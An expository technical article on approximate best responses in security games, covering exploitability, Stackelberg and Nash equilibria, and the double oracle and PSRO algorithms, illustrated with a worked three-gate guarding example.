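# Approximate best responses in security games: how far learned attackers and defenders can be trusted

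## Security games, best responses and what an equilibrium says about a defence

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who protects targets or a network with limited resources, and an attacker, who tries to harm them. Security agencies have used these models in practice. The ARMOR program helps the police at Los Angeles International Airport decide where to put road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the IRIS program assigns US federal air marshals to flights. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists further systems for Coast Guard patrols, fare inspection and wildlife protection. More recent work applies the models to computer networks, where the attacker is an intruder and a simulator generates the payoffs.

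Judging a defence in any of these models means working out how much an attacker could gain against it with the best possible attack. At an airport with a handful of terminals, a computer can find that attack by trying every terminal. A simulated network has too many possible attack plans to try them all, so researchers train an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, and use it in place of the best attack. How much harm this substitution does depends on what the best attack is needed for, which is easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand.

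### Three gates and one guard

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines the basic case. The attacker picks one target from a finite set, and the defender covers as many as the available resources allow. Each side has two payoffs per target, one if the target is attacked while covered and one if it is attacked while uncovered. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

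Take a site with three gates and one guard. An attack on an unguarded gate is worth 5 to the attacker at gate 1, 4 at gate 2 and 3 at gate 3. An attack on the guarded gate fails and is worth nothing. Whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker's payoffs are:

| | Attack gate 1 | Attack gate 2 | Attack gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard gate 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
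| Guard gate 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Guard gate 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A policy specifies what a player does next after anything the player might have observed. In the gate example, a policy is just the choice of a gate. In a game that unfolds over time, the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of moves. For example, a defender might see one of two alerts before each of ten moves and then choose between two actions. There are 2,046 possible alert histories, so the defender has 2 to the power 2,046 policies, a number with 616 digits. Each policy is still a single pure strategy, and so one row in a table like the one above, but the full table would be too large to write down.

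No single row is a good defence. A guard who always stands at gate 1 invites an attack on gate 2, worth 4, while a guard who always stands anywhere else invites an attack on gate 1, worth 5. If the guard moves to meet the attack, the attacker moves too. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that this cycle of responses can continue forever in a network with two routes and one perfect sensor. Wherever the sensor is, the attacker prefers the other route, so the defender then wants to move the sensor there.

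So the defender randomises. A mixture is a fixed probability distribution over a player's policies, from which the player draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Write $p$ for the defender's mixture and $q$ for the attacker's, and let $U_A(p,q)$ and $U_D(p,q)$ be the two players' expected payoffs. A best response to $p$ is an attacker policy with the highest expected payoff against it:

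$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a} \; U_A(p,a)$$

The attacker does not need to randomise here, because a weighted average of payoffs never exceeds the largest of them. An approximate best response is a policy meant to come close to $a^*$. It is called an epsilon-best response only if there is a proof that its payoff is at most epsilon below that of $a^*$.

Suppose the guard picks a gate uniformly at random. Each gate is then open two times in three, so an attack on gate 1 is worth 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 on average, an attack on gate 2 is worth 2.67 and an attack on gate 3 is worth 2. The attacker's best response is to attack gate 1, so a guard who picks uniformly gives up 3.33 on average.

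### The equilibrium, and how to measure distance from it

The defender can do better by moving probability from gate 3, where the attacker has least to win, to gate 1. This pays until the attacker no longer prefers any gate. If $c_i$ is the probability of guarding gate $i$, that point satisfies

$$5(1-c_1) = 4(1-c_2) = 3(1-c_3) = E, \qquad c_1+c_2+c_3 = 1$$

Solving for $E$ gives 120/47, or about 2.55. The guarding probabilities are 23/47, 17/47 and 7/47, about 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. No defence can hold the attacker to a lower payoff, because pushing the payoff at one gate below 2.55 means guarding it for more of the time, and that time has to come from another gate, where the payoff then rises above 2.55.

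In equilibrium, the attacker also randomises, attacking gate 1 with probability 0.255, gate 2 with probability 0.319 and gate 3 with probability 0.426. The least valuable gate gets the most attacks because the probabilities must leave the defender with nothing to gain by moving the guard. Guarding a gate saves, on average, its value times the probability of an attack there, which is 1.28 at every gate.

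The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In an epsilon-equilibrium some deviation may gain, but none gains more than epsilon. Exploitability is the smallest such epsilon for a given pair, the most that either player could gain by switching to a true best response:

$$\varepsilon(p,q) = \max\Big\{ \max_a U_A(p,a) - U_A(p,q),\;\; \max_d U_D(d,q) - U_D(p,q) \Big\}$$

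If the defender and the attacker both choose uniformly, the attacker earns 2.67 on average. Always attacking gate 1 would raise that to 3.33, a gain of 0.67. Always guarding gate 1 would cut the defender's average loss to 2.33, a gain of 0.33. Exploitability is the larger of the two gains, 0.67.

Papers define exploitability differently, which matters when comparing their figures. The formula above is the one in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026). *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds the two gains to get NashConv, here 1, and calls half of it exploitability, here 0.5. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that writers on two-player zero-sum games often use "exploitability" for the whole sum. The same pair of mixtures can therefore have an exploitability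 of 0.5, 0.67 or 1.

In a zero-sum game, the two best responses also give a lower and an upper bound on the equilibrium value. The defender loses 2.33 when best responding to the uniform attacker, and the attacker gains 3.33 when best responding to the uniform guard, so the equilibrium value of 2.55 must lie between them. Best responses to any other pair of mixed strategies would also bound it. This is useful in games too large to solve, provided that both best responses are exact.

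### Why a list of attackers is not enough

An easier way to score a defence, used in many benchmarks, is to write down some attackers and measure how it does against each. In CAGE Challenge 2, a contest in defending a simulated 13-host network, the attackers follow scripts such as BLine and Meander, as *Strategic Cyber Defense via Reinforcement Learning-Guided Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) describes.

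If the list for the three gates contains only an attacker who always goes for gate 1, the top score goes to the guard who never leaves gate 1 and loses nothing. The equilibrium mixture loses 2.55 to the same attacker and ranks far below. But if the attacker switches to gate 2, the top-ranked guard loses 4. A longer list helps only if it includes the attack that the defence has left open, and a defender who trains against the list has a strong incentive to leave open whatever is missing from it.

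Playing against a strong opponent can also understate how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, and matched it against a near-equilibrium player, which won 0.72 a game. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, or about 2.39 a game averaged over the two seats, so an opponent that exploited the agent as fully as possible could have won more than three times as much. The gap arises because an equilibrium player avoids being exploited but makes no special effort to exploit others.

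One objection to assuming a best response is that real attackers do not know the defender's probabilities and have habits. If the defender knows that the attacker will always choose gate 1, guarding with the equilibrium mixture gives up 2.55 for no benefit. The objection holds only if the attacker keeps the habit when faced with the defence. Lanier and colleagues describe network attackers as probing for weaknesses and changing tactics when blocked. Such an attacker would eventually arrive at the best response, so a defence's score against last year's habits is a poor guide to its performance next year.

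### What the equilibrium promises in a zero-sum game

For a zero-sum game the case for the equilibrium is very strong. With $U_A$ as the attacker's gain and the defender's loss,

$$\min_p \max_q U_A(p,q) \;=\; \max_q \min_p U_A(p,q) \;=\; v$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game, 2.55 for the gates. A defender who plays an equilibrium mixture loses at most $v$ on average against any attacker, including one who knows the mixture or one nobody anticipated. An attacker who fails to best-respond can only reduce the defender's average loss.

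The guarantee weakens gradually for defences that are not at equilibrium. If a true best response to such a defence takes $v$ + 0.1 on average, then no attacker takes more than that on average. The cap holds because one number measures both the attacker's success and the defender's harm, so finding the attacker's best option also finds the defender's worst case.

The guarantee applies to the average loss over the defender's random draw. On any given day the guard may be at the wrong gate, in which case the loss is 5, 4 or 3.

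### What it does not promise when the two sides want different things

Most security problems are general-sum rather than zero-sum games, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, and the defender may care about neither. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that none of the deployed applications they discuss is zero-sum.

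Suppose the site has a fourth gate, where an unguarded attack is worth 2.5 to the attacker and loses the defender 10, and everything else stays the same. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. The attacker earns 2.55 at each of the first three gates and would earn 0.05 less by switching to the fourth. Since the attacker never visits the fourth gate, the defender has no reason to guard it. Exploitability is exactly zero, but the defender would still lose 10 if an attacker with slightly different payoffs, or one who made a small calculation error, chose the fourth gate.

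An equilibrium defence, even when correctly calculated, need not minimise the defender's own worst loss. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a security game with one attack, the defender's Nash mixtures are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. In their example, one guard protects three targets, and the attacker gets 1 at any uncovered target and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 for a miss. The Nash defence covers each target a third of the time, which guarantees the defender only 1/3. Covering them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 guarantees 6/11.

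Lanier and colleagues write in their introduction that no attacker strategy can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than the equilibrium's exploitability. The claim is correct about the attacker's gain, but the games they study are general-sum, so it does not limit the defender's loss.

A defender can limit its expected loss by treating the game as zero-sum, assuming the attacker wants only to maximise the defender's losses. If the losses at gates 1 to 4 are 5, 4, 3 and 10, the solution guards gate 4 with probability 0.64, gate 1 with 0.27, gate 2 with 0.09 and gate 3 never. The expected loss is then at most 3.64, whichever gate is attacked. However, this strategy adds 1.08 to the average loss against the attacker the defender actually expects.

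### When the attacker moves second

So far neither side has seen the other's choice, but security planners often assume that the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker watches for a while, learns the probabilities (though not the draw on the day) and then chooses. This is a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. Its usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is the defender's best commitment if the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favour.

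Commitment can change the answer a great deal. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the row player chooses between $a$ and $b$ and the column player between $c$ and $d$, with these payoffs, row player first:

| | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| $b$ | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row $a$ always gives the row player a higher payoff than row $b$, so in simultaneous play the row player chooses $a$, the column player responds with $c$, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to playing $a$ and $b$ with probability one half each, the column player is indifferent between $c$ and $d$, chooses $d$, and the row player gets 2.5 on average.

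In zero-sum games there is no difference, because the equilibrium mixture is also the best one to reveal. The three-gate defender loses 2.55 whether or not the attacker has been watching. Lin and colleagues prove the same for a slightly wider class of games, in which the defender's payoff is a fixed negative multiple of the attacker's.

The main result of Korzhyk and colleagues for general-sum security games is that every Stackelberg defence is also a Nash defence if two conditions hold. The attacker must make a single attack, and any resource that can cover a group of targets must also be able to cover any part of that group. The Los Angeles airport problem meets both conditions. The air marshal problem fails the second, since a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues also generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each setting, and found that failing only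 the second condition seldom mattered. In under 6% of games, the Stackelberg defence was not part of any Nash equilibrium, and this never happened once there were enough schedules to choose from.

But with several simultaneous attacks, the Nash equilibrium and the best public commitment can differ. In one of their examples, the attacker can strike two of three targets at once and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked without cover and 10 if it is attacked with cover. For each of the other two targets, the loss is 3 without cover and nothing with it. In the Nash equilibrium, the sensitive target is certain to be attacked and guarding it would save only 1, so the guard never goes there. A defender who commits in public puts the guard there two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere. The defender's expected loss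 is 5 with commitment and 12.5 without.

The tie-breaking rule is questionable. Optimal mixtures usually work by making the attacker indifferent, as in the gates example, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the indifferent attacker then does what suits the defender. Bulinski and colleagues prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixture with a harmful tie. In a harmful tie, the follower has another, equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. Ties are harmless in zero-sum games, because two attacks that are equal for the attacker are also equal for the defender.

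A near-tie, such as the one at gate four, can do the same damage. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the follower responds perfectly. It lets the follower choose any response within some margin $\delta$ of the best one, assumes the choice that hurts the leader most, and looks for the commitment that does best under that assumption. Under the standard concept, an analyst may delete any response that can never be the follower's best. This would remove gate four, because no way of guarding makes it the attacker's best target, but the paper points out that such deletions are no longer safe when the follower is imperfect.

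In this case, the defender loses almost nothing by repairing the defence. Guarding the first three gates with probabilities 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 raises the attacker's payoff at gate 1 from 2.55 to 2.6, which makes gate 4 less attractive by comparison. The table compares this defence with the other two.

| Guarding probabilities, gates 1 to 4 | Loss to a best-responding attacker | What the attacker gives up by choosing gate four | Worst average loss to any attacker |
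|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.36, 0.15, 0 (equilibrium) | 2.55 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.48, 0.36, 0.16, 0 (shifted) | 2.60 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.27, 0.09, 0, 0.64 (zero-sum in the defender's losses) | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.64 |

The right row depends on how far the defender trusts the estimates of what the attacker wants. By exploitability, the first row is perfect and the other two are worse, but that measure doesn't account for how reliable the estimates are.

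### Finding an equilibrium without writing down the game

Solving the gates example by hand takes two lines of algebra because each player has only three policies. With 2 to the power 2,046 policies, there are too many equations to write down. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping a pool of policies for each player, starting with one or a few. It solves the restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies in their pool. It then calls an oracle for each player, which is any procedure that takes the opponent's mixture and returns a response to it, and adds the responses to the pools. It repeats these steps until neither response does better than the player's current mixture.

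In the gates example, each player's pool starts with one policy. The defender guards gate 1 and the attacker attacks gate 1, so the restricted game is worth 0 to the attacker. The attacker's best response is to attack gate 2. Adding this policy to the attacker's pool raises the value of the restricted game to 4, and the defender's best response is then to guard gate 2. Once both pools cover both gates, the defender guards gate 1 with probability 5/9 and gate 2 with probability 4/9 in equilibrium, and the restricted game is worth 2.22.

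That figure is below 2.55, the best any defence can achieve in the full game, only because the attacker in the restricted game can't choose gate 3. The oracle searches the full game, finds that gate 3 is unguarded and worth 3, and adds it. The restricted game is then worth 3, and the defender's best response is to guard gate 3. Adding that response makes the restricted game the same as the full game, worth 2.55. Neither side can improve, so the algorithm stops.

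Here the pools ended up holding every policy, but the hope is that in large games they will not have to. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that with exact best responses the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, since there are only finitely many policies to add.

Computing the oracle's best response is the hard part. Once one player's mixture is fixed, the other faces a single-player decision problem, but that problem can still be enormous. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes the exact best response in a simulated network as intractable. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the version of double oracle that learns its responses by reinforcement learning. It also estimates the payoff table, the matrix of payoffs for every pair of policies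 in the pools, by running the simulator. *CyGym* (2025), a framework for modelling cyber defence as a game, builds on PSRO.

If the learned attacker in the three-gate game misses gate 3, it finds nothing better than the 2.22 it already has. The defender's oracle finds no improvement either, so the algorithm stops. It returns a mixed strategy that never guards gate 3 and certifies that the defender concedes 2.22, when the defender actually concedes 3.

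### A learned response gives only a lower bound

The mistake always runs in this direction. Exploitability involves a maximum over all policies. A learned response is one of those policies, so its expected payoff cannot exceed the maximum and may fall well short:

$$U_A(p,\hat a) \;\le\; \max_a U_A(p,a)$$

The measured exploitability is the gain that a particular learned response $\hat a$ achieves. If a learned attacker gains a lot against a defence, the weakness is real, because the attacker has exploited it. If it gains nothing, either the defence is sound or the learner was weak, and the measurement alone doesn't show which. Against the uniform guard, a learner that settles on gate 2 earns 2.67, the same as the uniform attacker, so the measured exploitability is 0, although the true exploitability is 0.67.

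Sampling error is the one exception, because researchers estimate payoffs by averaging over a finite number of episodes, and that average can come out too high. An attack on gate 1 against the uniform guard pays 5 two times in three and nothing otherwise, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.24. The estimate could easily be 3.5 when the true payoff is 3.33. The bias gets worse if researchers train several attackers and report the highest score from the same episodes they used to pick the winner. Evaluating the chosen attacker on more, new episodes fixes this, but it doesn't help if that attacker never found the right gate.

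Only experiments can show how loose the bound can be. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned exploiter in a simplified form of Texas hold'em against a player who calls every bet, a strategy whose weakness they could calculate exactly. The exploiter found 69% of that weakness, even though the player was very bad and its flaw very simple.

The same ambiguity affects trends. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained small neural networks as best responses to successive versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The networks won about 1.0 a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent had probably improved, but a stronger agent is also harder to learn to beat, so some of the fall may have come from the networks falling further short of a true best response. The paper treats the scores as lower bounds on how much an opponent could win.

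Lin and colleagues state that, in their network game, if both players' oracles are exact and neither finds a gain, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. With heuristic oracles, finding no gain does not guarantee this. Bighashdel and colleagues relay the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a solution that a limited search fails to improve on, explained as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". This makes the resources part of the result, so an exploitability of 0.02 means little without knowing what kind of attacker was used and how long it searched.

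## What double oracle guarantees when responses are inexact

A search that finds no gain for the attacker is better evidence for a defence if there is a known limit on how much gain the search can miss. An exact oracle misses none, and double oracle with exact oracles ends at an equilibrium of the full game. The same proof works for an inexact oracle if we add a term for the gain the oracle may miss, but that term is hard to put a number on.

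### Exact responses

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot that chooses a route across a building while an opponent chooses where to hide sensors. Against any fixed mixture of sensor placements, each location has an expected cost, so the robot's best response is a lowest-cost path, which Dijkstra's algorithm computes exactly. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, solving the whole game as one linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran short of memory. Double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds.

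The loop has to stop, since a finite game has only finitely many policies to add. Now suppose that in some round the oracles add nothing. The attacker's best response $a^*$ to the defender's mixture $p$ is then already in the attacker's pool. Since $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no policy in that pool earns more against $p$ than $q$ does. Therefore

$$\max_a U_A(p,a) \;=\; U_A(p,a^*) \;\le\; U_A(p,q)$$

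The maximum on the left is over every attacker policy in the full game, so the attacker cannot gain by switching to any of them. The same argument applies to the defender, so $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

Nothing in this argument needs the game to be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, McMahan and colleagues also use the lower and upper bounds that best responses give on the value, and stop the loop as soon as the two are close enough. For the three-gate game the bounds move as follows:

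| Round | Gates in attacker's pool | Gates in defender's pool | Lower bound on value | Upper bound on value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2.22 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |

Bounds from earlier rounds stay valid, so after round 3 the value must lie between 2.22 and 3, even though round 4 alone gives a much wider range.

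### One extra term

Now let the attacker's oracle return some policy $\hat a$ that may not be the best. Suppose two things are known. The response gains at most $\delta$ over the current mixture, and the oracle never falls short of the true best response by more than $\eta$. Then

$$\max_a U_A(p,a) - U_A(p,q) \;\le\; \big[U_A(p,\hat a)+\eta\big] - U_A(p,q) \;\le\; \delta+\eta$$

The first step uses the limit on the oracle's shortfall and the second uses the small gain. If the same two facts hold for the defender, no deviation by either player gains more than $\delta+\eta$, and the pair is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to $\delta+\eta$. (This takes the payoffs as exact; errors in the payoff table add a term of their own.)

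In a zero-sum game, the defender's average loss to any attacker is therefore at most $v + 2(\delta+\eta)$. The attacker can add at most $\delta+\eta$ to the current payoff, and the current payoff is at most $\delta+\eta$ above $v$, since otherwise the defender could gain more than $\delta+\eta$ by switching strategies. A defender who only wants a cap on the loss can ignore the defender's oracle, because the loss is at most $U_A(p,\hat a)+\eta$ even if that oracle failed to find better defences.

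The proof depends only on the final mixtures, so errors in earlier rounds do not affect it. Suppose that in round 1 the attacker's oracle returns gate 3, worth 3, when gate 2 is worth 4. This shortfall of 1 is larger than the 0.78 at stake in round 3. If every later call is exact, the loop still adds gate 2 and ends at 2.55, but it takes longer.

A mistake in the last round is different. If the attacker's oracle misses gate 3 in round 3, the loop stops, as in the previous section, with a measured exploitability of zero and a defence that loses 3 at the unguarded gate. The bounds don't reveal the mistake either, because the upper bound falls from 3 to 2.22 and meets the lower bound at this incorrect value.

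The inequality still holds. The oracle's shortfall $\eta$ in that round was 0.78, and adding it to the observed gain of zero gives 0.78, the exploitability in the table. Someone who knew $\eta$ would have drawn the right conclusion, but measuring it requires the payoff of the true best response, which the oracle failed to find.

Reinforcement learning does not provide a value for $\eta$. A flat training curve shows that this learner has stopped improving against this opponent, but the curve looks the same whether the learner has found the best gate or is stuck on gate 2. In the poker test from the previous section, Timbers and colleagues knew that their exploiter had found 69% of a weakness only because they could calculate the full weakness by other means.

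It also matters which side's oracle is inexact. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies a team of defenders who all follow one fixed rule. A central planner varies what they do by hiding parts of the map from each of them. The attackers choose from a short library of hand-written rules. The attacker's oracle tries every rule, so it is exact up to sampling error. The defender's oracle is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. On a street map with 200 junctions, the defence cut the expected number of captured flags from 2 to 0.

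The learned oracle does not weaken that result. The defender's loss is sound because the search covered every attacker rule in the library, and no defence can improve on a loss of zero. Frost and colleagues still call the outcome an "approximate empirical equilibrium", and the zero loss holds only against attackers who use a rule from the library.

### Better responses and best responses

The loop does not need best responses for most of a run. If a response earns more against $p$ than the current mixture $q$ does, it cannot be in the attacker's pool, because no policy in the pool improves on a restricted equilibrium. So any improving response enlarges the pool, even if it is far from the best, and a loop that adds only improving responses must still end after finitely many rounds.

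An improving response is easy to verify by running it in the simulator enough times and comparing the averages. Stopping is harder to justify, because showing that no improving response exists means ruling out every other policy. A weak oracle can therefore work well for many rounds and then end the run at a bad solution, because its first failure to find an improvement looks the same as there being none to find.

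This suggests using quick searches as long as they keep finding gains, and saving the heaviest search for the mixtures that the loop would otherwise return. If the heavy search finds a gain, the loop continues.

### How hard the oracle's problem is

Replacing the learner with an exact algorithm would not guarantee that double oracle runs quickly. Zhang and Sandholm attribute its running time to the best-response problems and the number of rounds, and neither has a good worst case.

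Once the opponent's mixture is fixed, the player faces a single-player problem and usually sees only part of the situation. A network intruder, for example, does not know which defender policy was drawn at the start or what the defender has noticed. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Solving one is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. No efficient algorithm is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so particular games can still be easy.

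McMahan and colleagues kept their oracle exact by assuming this difficulty away. Their robot cannot detect the sensors, so it learns nothing along the route that would change its plan and can choose the whole path in advance. They note that a robot able to check whether a corridor was being watched would face a harder problem, and that their method would give it a suboptimal plan. Network attackers face this harder problem, since they mostly probe and react.

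Even a perfect, instant oracle does not make every game tractable. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (2015) shows that best-response oracles for both players reduce the time needed to solve a zero-sum game with $N$ policies from roughly $N$ steps to roughly $\sqrt{N}$. For the defender with $2^{2046}$ policies, that is still roughly $2^{1023}$ steps.

### The bigger-number game

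That general bound leaves open whether double oracle in particular does better. Zhang and Sandholm show that it can do very badly in a game with a trivial solution. Two players each name a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, except that a number exactly one higher than the opponent's wins 2. Equal numbers score nothing. With four numbers, the row player's payoffs are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
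|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number, $n-1$. Suppose both pools start with only 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins 2, while any larger number wins only 1. Once 1 is in the pools, both players name it in the restricted equilibrium, and the best response to that is 2. Each round adds one number in this way until the pools reach $n-1$. Before then, either player could gain 2 by deviating from the restricted equilibrium, which is the largest payoff in the game. Stopping early with a looser tolerance doesn't help, because exploitability stays at its maximum until it drops to zero.

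So far this shows only that a game with $n$ policies can take about $n$ rounds. The number of rounds becomes exponential in the number of states when the game is played in a compact form. Suppose $n = 2^k$ and the players write their numbers in binary, one digit per move, without seeing each other's digits. Scoring the game requires tracking only whether the numbers are equal so far, whether one player is certain to finish more than one ahead, or whether a player is ahead but might still finish exactly one higher, as 1000 does against 0111. Counting which player is ahead, that makes at most five conditions per digit. With 40 digits, the game has about 200 states and more than a trillion policies. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, from random starting policies, the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to $2^k$, which means hundreds of billions of rounds for 40 digits.

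Every oracle call in this example is exact, which is part of the problem. An oracle that answered 0 with $n-1$ would win 1 point instead of 2. That shortfall of 1 would make it a poor oracle by the measure of the previous pages, but the loop would finish almost at once. The best response to the current mixture is therefore not always the most useful policy to add.

Adding a response only when it gains at least some minimum amount does not fix the problem in the bigger-number game, because every response there gains 2. The rule does block another of the paper's constructions, which relies on adding responses that gain nothing.

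These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice double oracle reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate. They also describe a game in which one player tries to guess the other's binary string. Every exact equilibrium of that game needs exponentially many policies, but double oracle gets within epsilon of equilibrium in about 1/epsilon rounds. Nobody has a test for determining beforehand whether a given network simulation resembles these games or the worst cases.

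### Why a longer run can give a worse defence

If a run may have to stop before it converges, the quality of the mixture when it stops matters more than the eventual equilibrium. In double oracle, the mixture can get worse from one round to the next. In the table for the three gates, exploitability falls to 0.78 in round 3 and then jumps to 3 in round 4. The attacker has just discovered gate 3 and moves there entirely because no strategy in the defender's pool guards it, while a defender not limited to the pool could guard it and lose nothing.

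In that run the defender's own worst loss never went up. It can. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a game with three policies and these payoffs for the row player:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both pools hold only the first policy, the best response is the second, which gains 1. Once both pools hold the first two policies, both players put all their weight on the second, because it beats the first. The third policy beats the second by 2, but the restricted game doesn't include it, so neither player has a reason to hedge against it. The extra round of exact computation has therefore doubled the amount by which either player can be exploited, from 1 to 2. (The paper adds the two players' gains and reports a rise from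 2 to 4.)

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, extend the example to nine policies and find that exploitability rises in every round except the last.

Their remedy is to choose the weights differently. Anytime double oracle solves two games in each round. In one, the defender may use only policies in the pool $P_D$ while the attacker may use any policy whatever, so the defender's mixture is the one that attains

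$$\min_{p \in \Delta(P_D)} \; \max_{a} \; U_A(p,a)$$

where $\Delta(P_D)$ is the set of mixtures over the pool. The other game swaps the roles. Because pools only grow, each round takes the minimum over a larger set than the round before, and the worst loss cannot rise. In the three-policy example this method puts weight 2/3 on the first policy and 1/3 on the second. Either of the two good replies then gains just 2/3.

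However, the formula contains a maximum over every attacker policy, and computing it means finding a best response again. Anytime PSRO, the version for large games, trains one attacker continuously by reinforcement learning while a second algorithm keeps shifting the defender's weights toward whatever has done well against that attacker. In the 2024 paper, McAleer and colleagues prove that exploitability never rises by more than a small amount from one round to the next, assuming the attacker is an exact best response at every inner step. Without that assumption, the earlier failure returns. If the attacker in training never tries gate 3, the defender's weights settle on the first two gates, and the reported loss is 2.22.

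When several responses are equally good, even the exact version must add one that is not yet in the pool, or it can get stuck at high exploitability. The 2022 paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning may have difficulty finding new best responses. In its experiments, anytime PSRO gave smoother and usually lower exploitability than PSRO, but in Leduc poker both ended with exploitability far above what a specialised poker-solving algorithm would reach.

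### Choosing what to add

Changing the weights does not change the pool, and some pools grow slowly whatever the weights. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses an enlarged rock-paper-scissors whose actions form a ring, each beating one neighbour and losing to the other. If the number of actions is odd, the only equilibrium mixes equally over all of them, so a method that adds one deterministic policy at a time must add every action before it can play the equilibrium. The six-action version in the paper is an exception, because mixing equally over every second action is also an equilibrium.

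Self-play PSRO therefore also adds a randomised policy in each round. While the opponent's response trains against the pool, a new policy trains against that response, and the method adds the new policy's average over training to the pool. This needs more computation but no additional simulator episodes. In Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small Battleship game, self-play PSRO reached low exploitability much sooner than PSRO or anytime PSRO. However, it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO. Switching methods partway has been suggested, but without a principled rule for when to switch.

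Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trace the slow growth to computing the mixture from only the payoffs inside the pool. They prove that for every rule that does this, there is a game in which the loop either fails to reach an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy, even with exact responses. The bigger-number game is one example. In some of these games, a different choice of mixtures would let the loop finish in a few rounds.

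Global PSRO trains several candidate responses per round, each against a different mixture over the pool. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture over the enlarged pool would be. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the attacking policy trained to make that estimate. On the 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, after about 154 million simulator steps, estimated exploitability was 0.046 for global PSRO, 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.191 for anytime PSRO.

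Goofspiel with 13 cards is too big to check exactly without heavy computation, so those numbers come from a learned attacker given a large amount of training. Any weakness the attacker misses lowers the estimate, and an unfinished search for the best weights raises it. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the figure 0.046. Global PSRO also came out ahead in the smaller games, where an exact check was possible, except in tiny Kuhn poker. The convergence theorem again assumes an exact oracle.

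A proof of fast convergence may also cover less than the full game. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) solves the restricted game faster. Its algorithm gives each policy a weight that grows with its past success. Earlier methods reset all weights to equal whenever a new policy was added, but this one gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. Computing that weight takes a single payoff evaluation against the opponent's average past play. After $T$ steps with $k$ policies in the larger pool, exploitability is at most of order $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that the cost of inserting new policies grows no faster than $k$.

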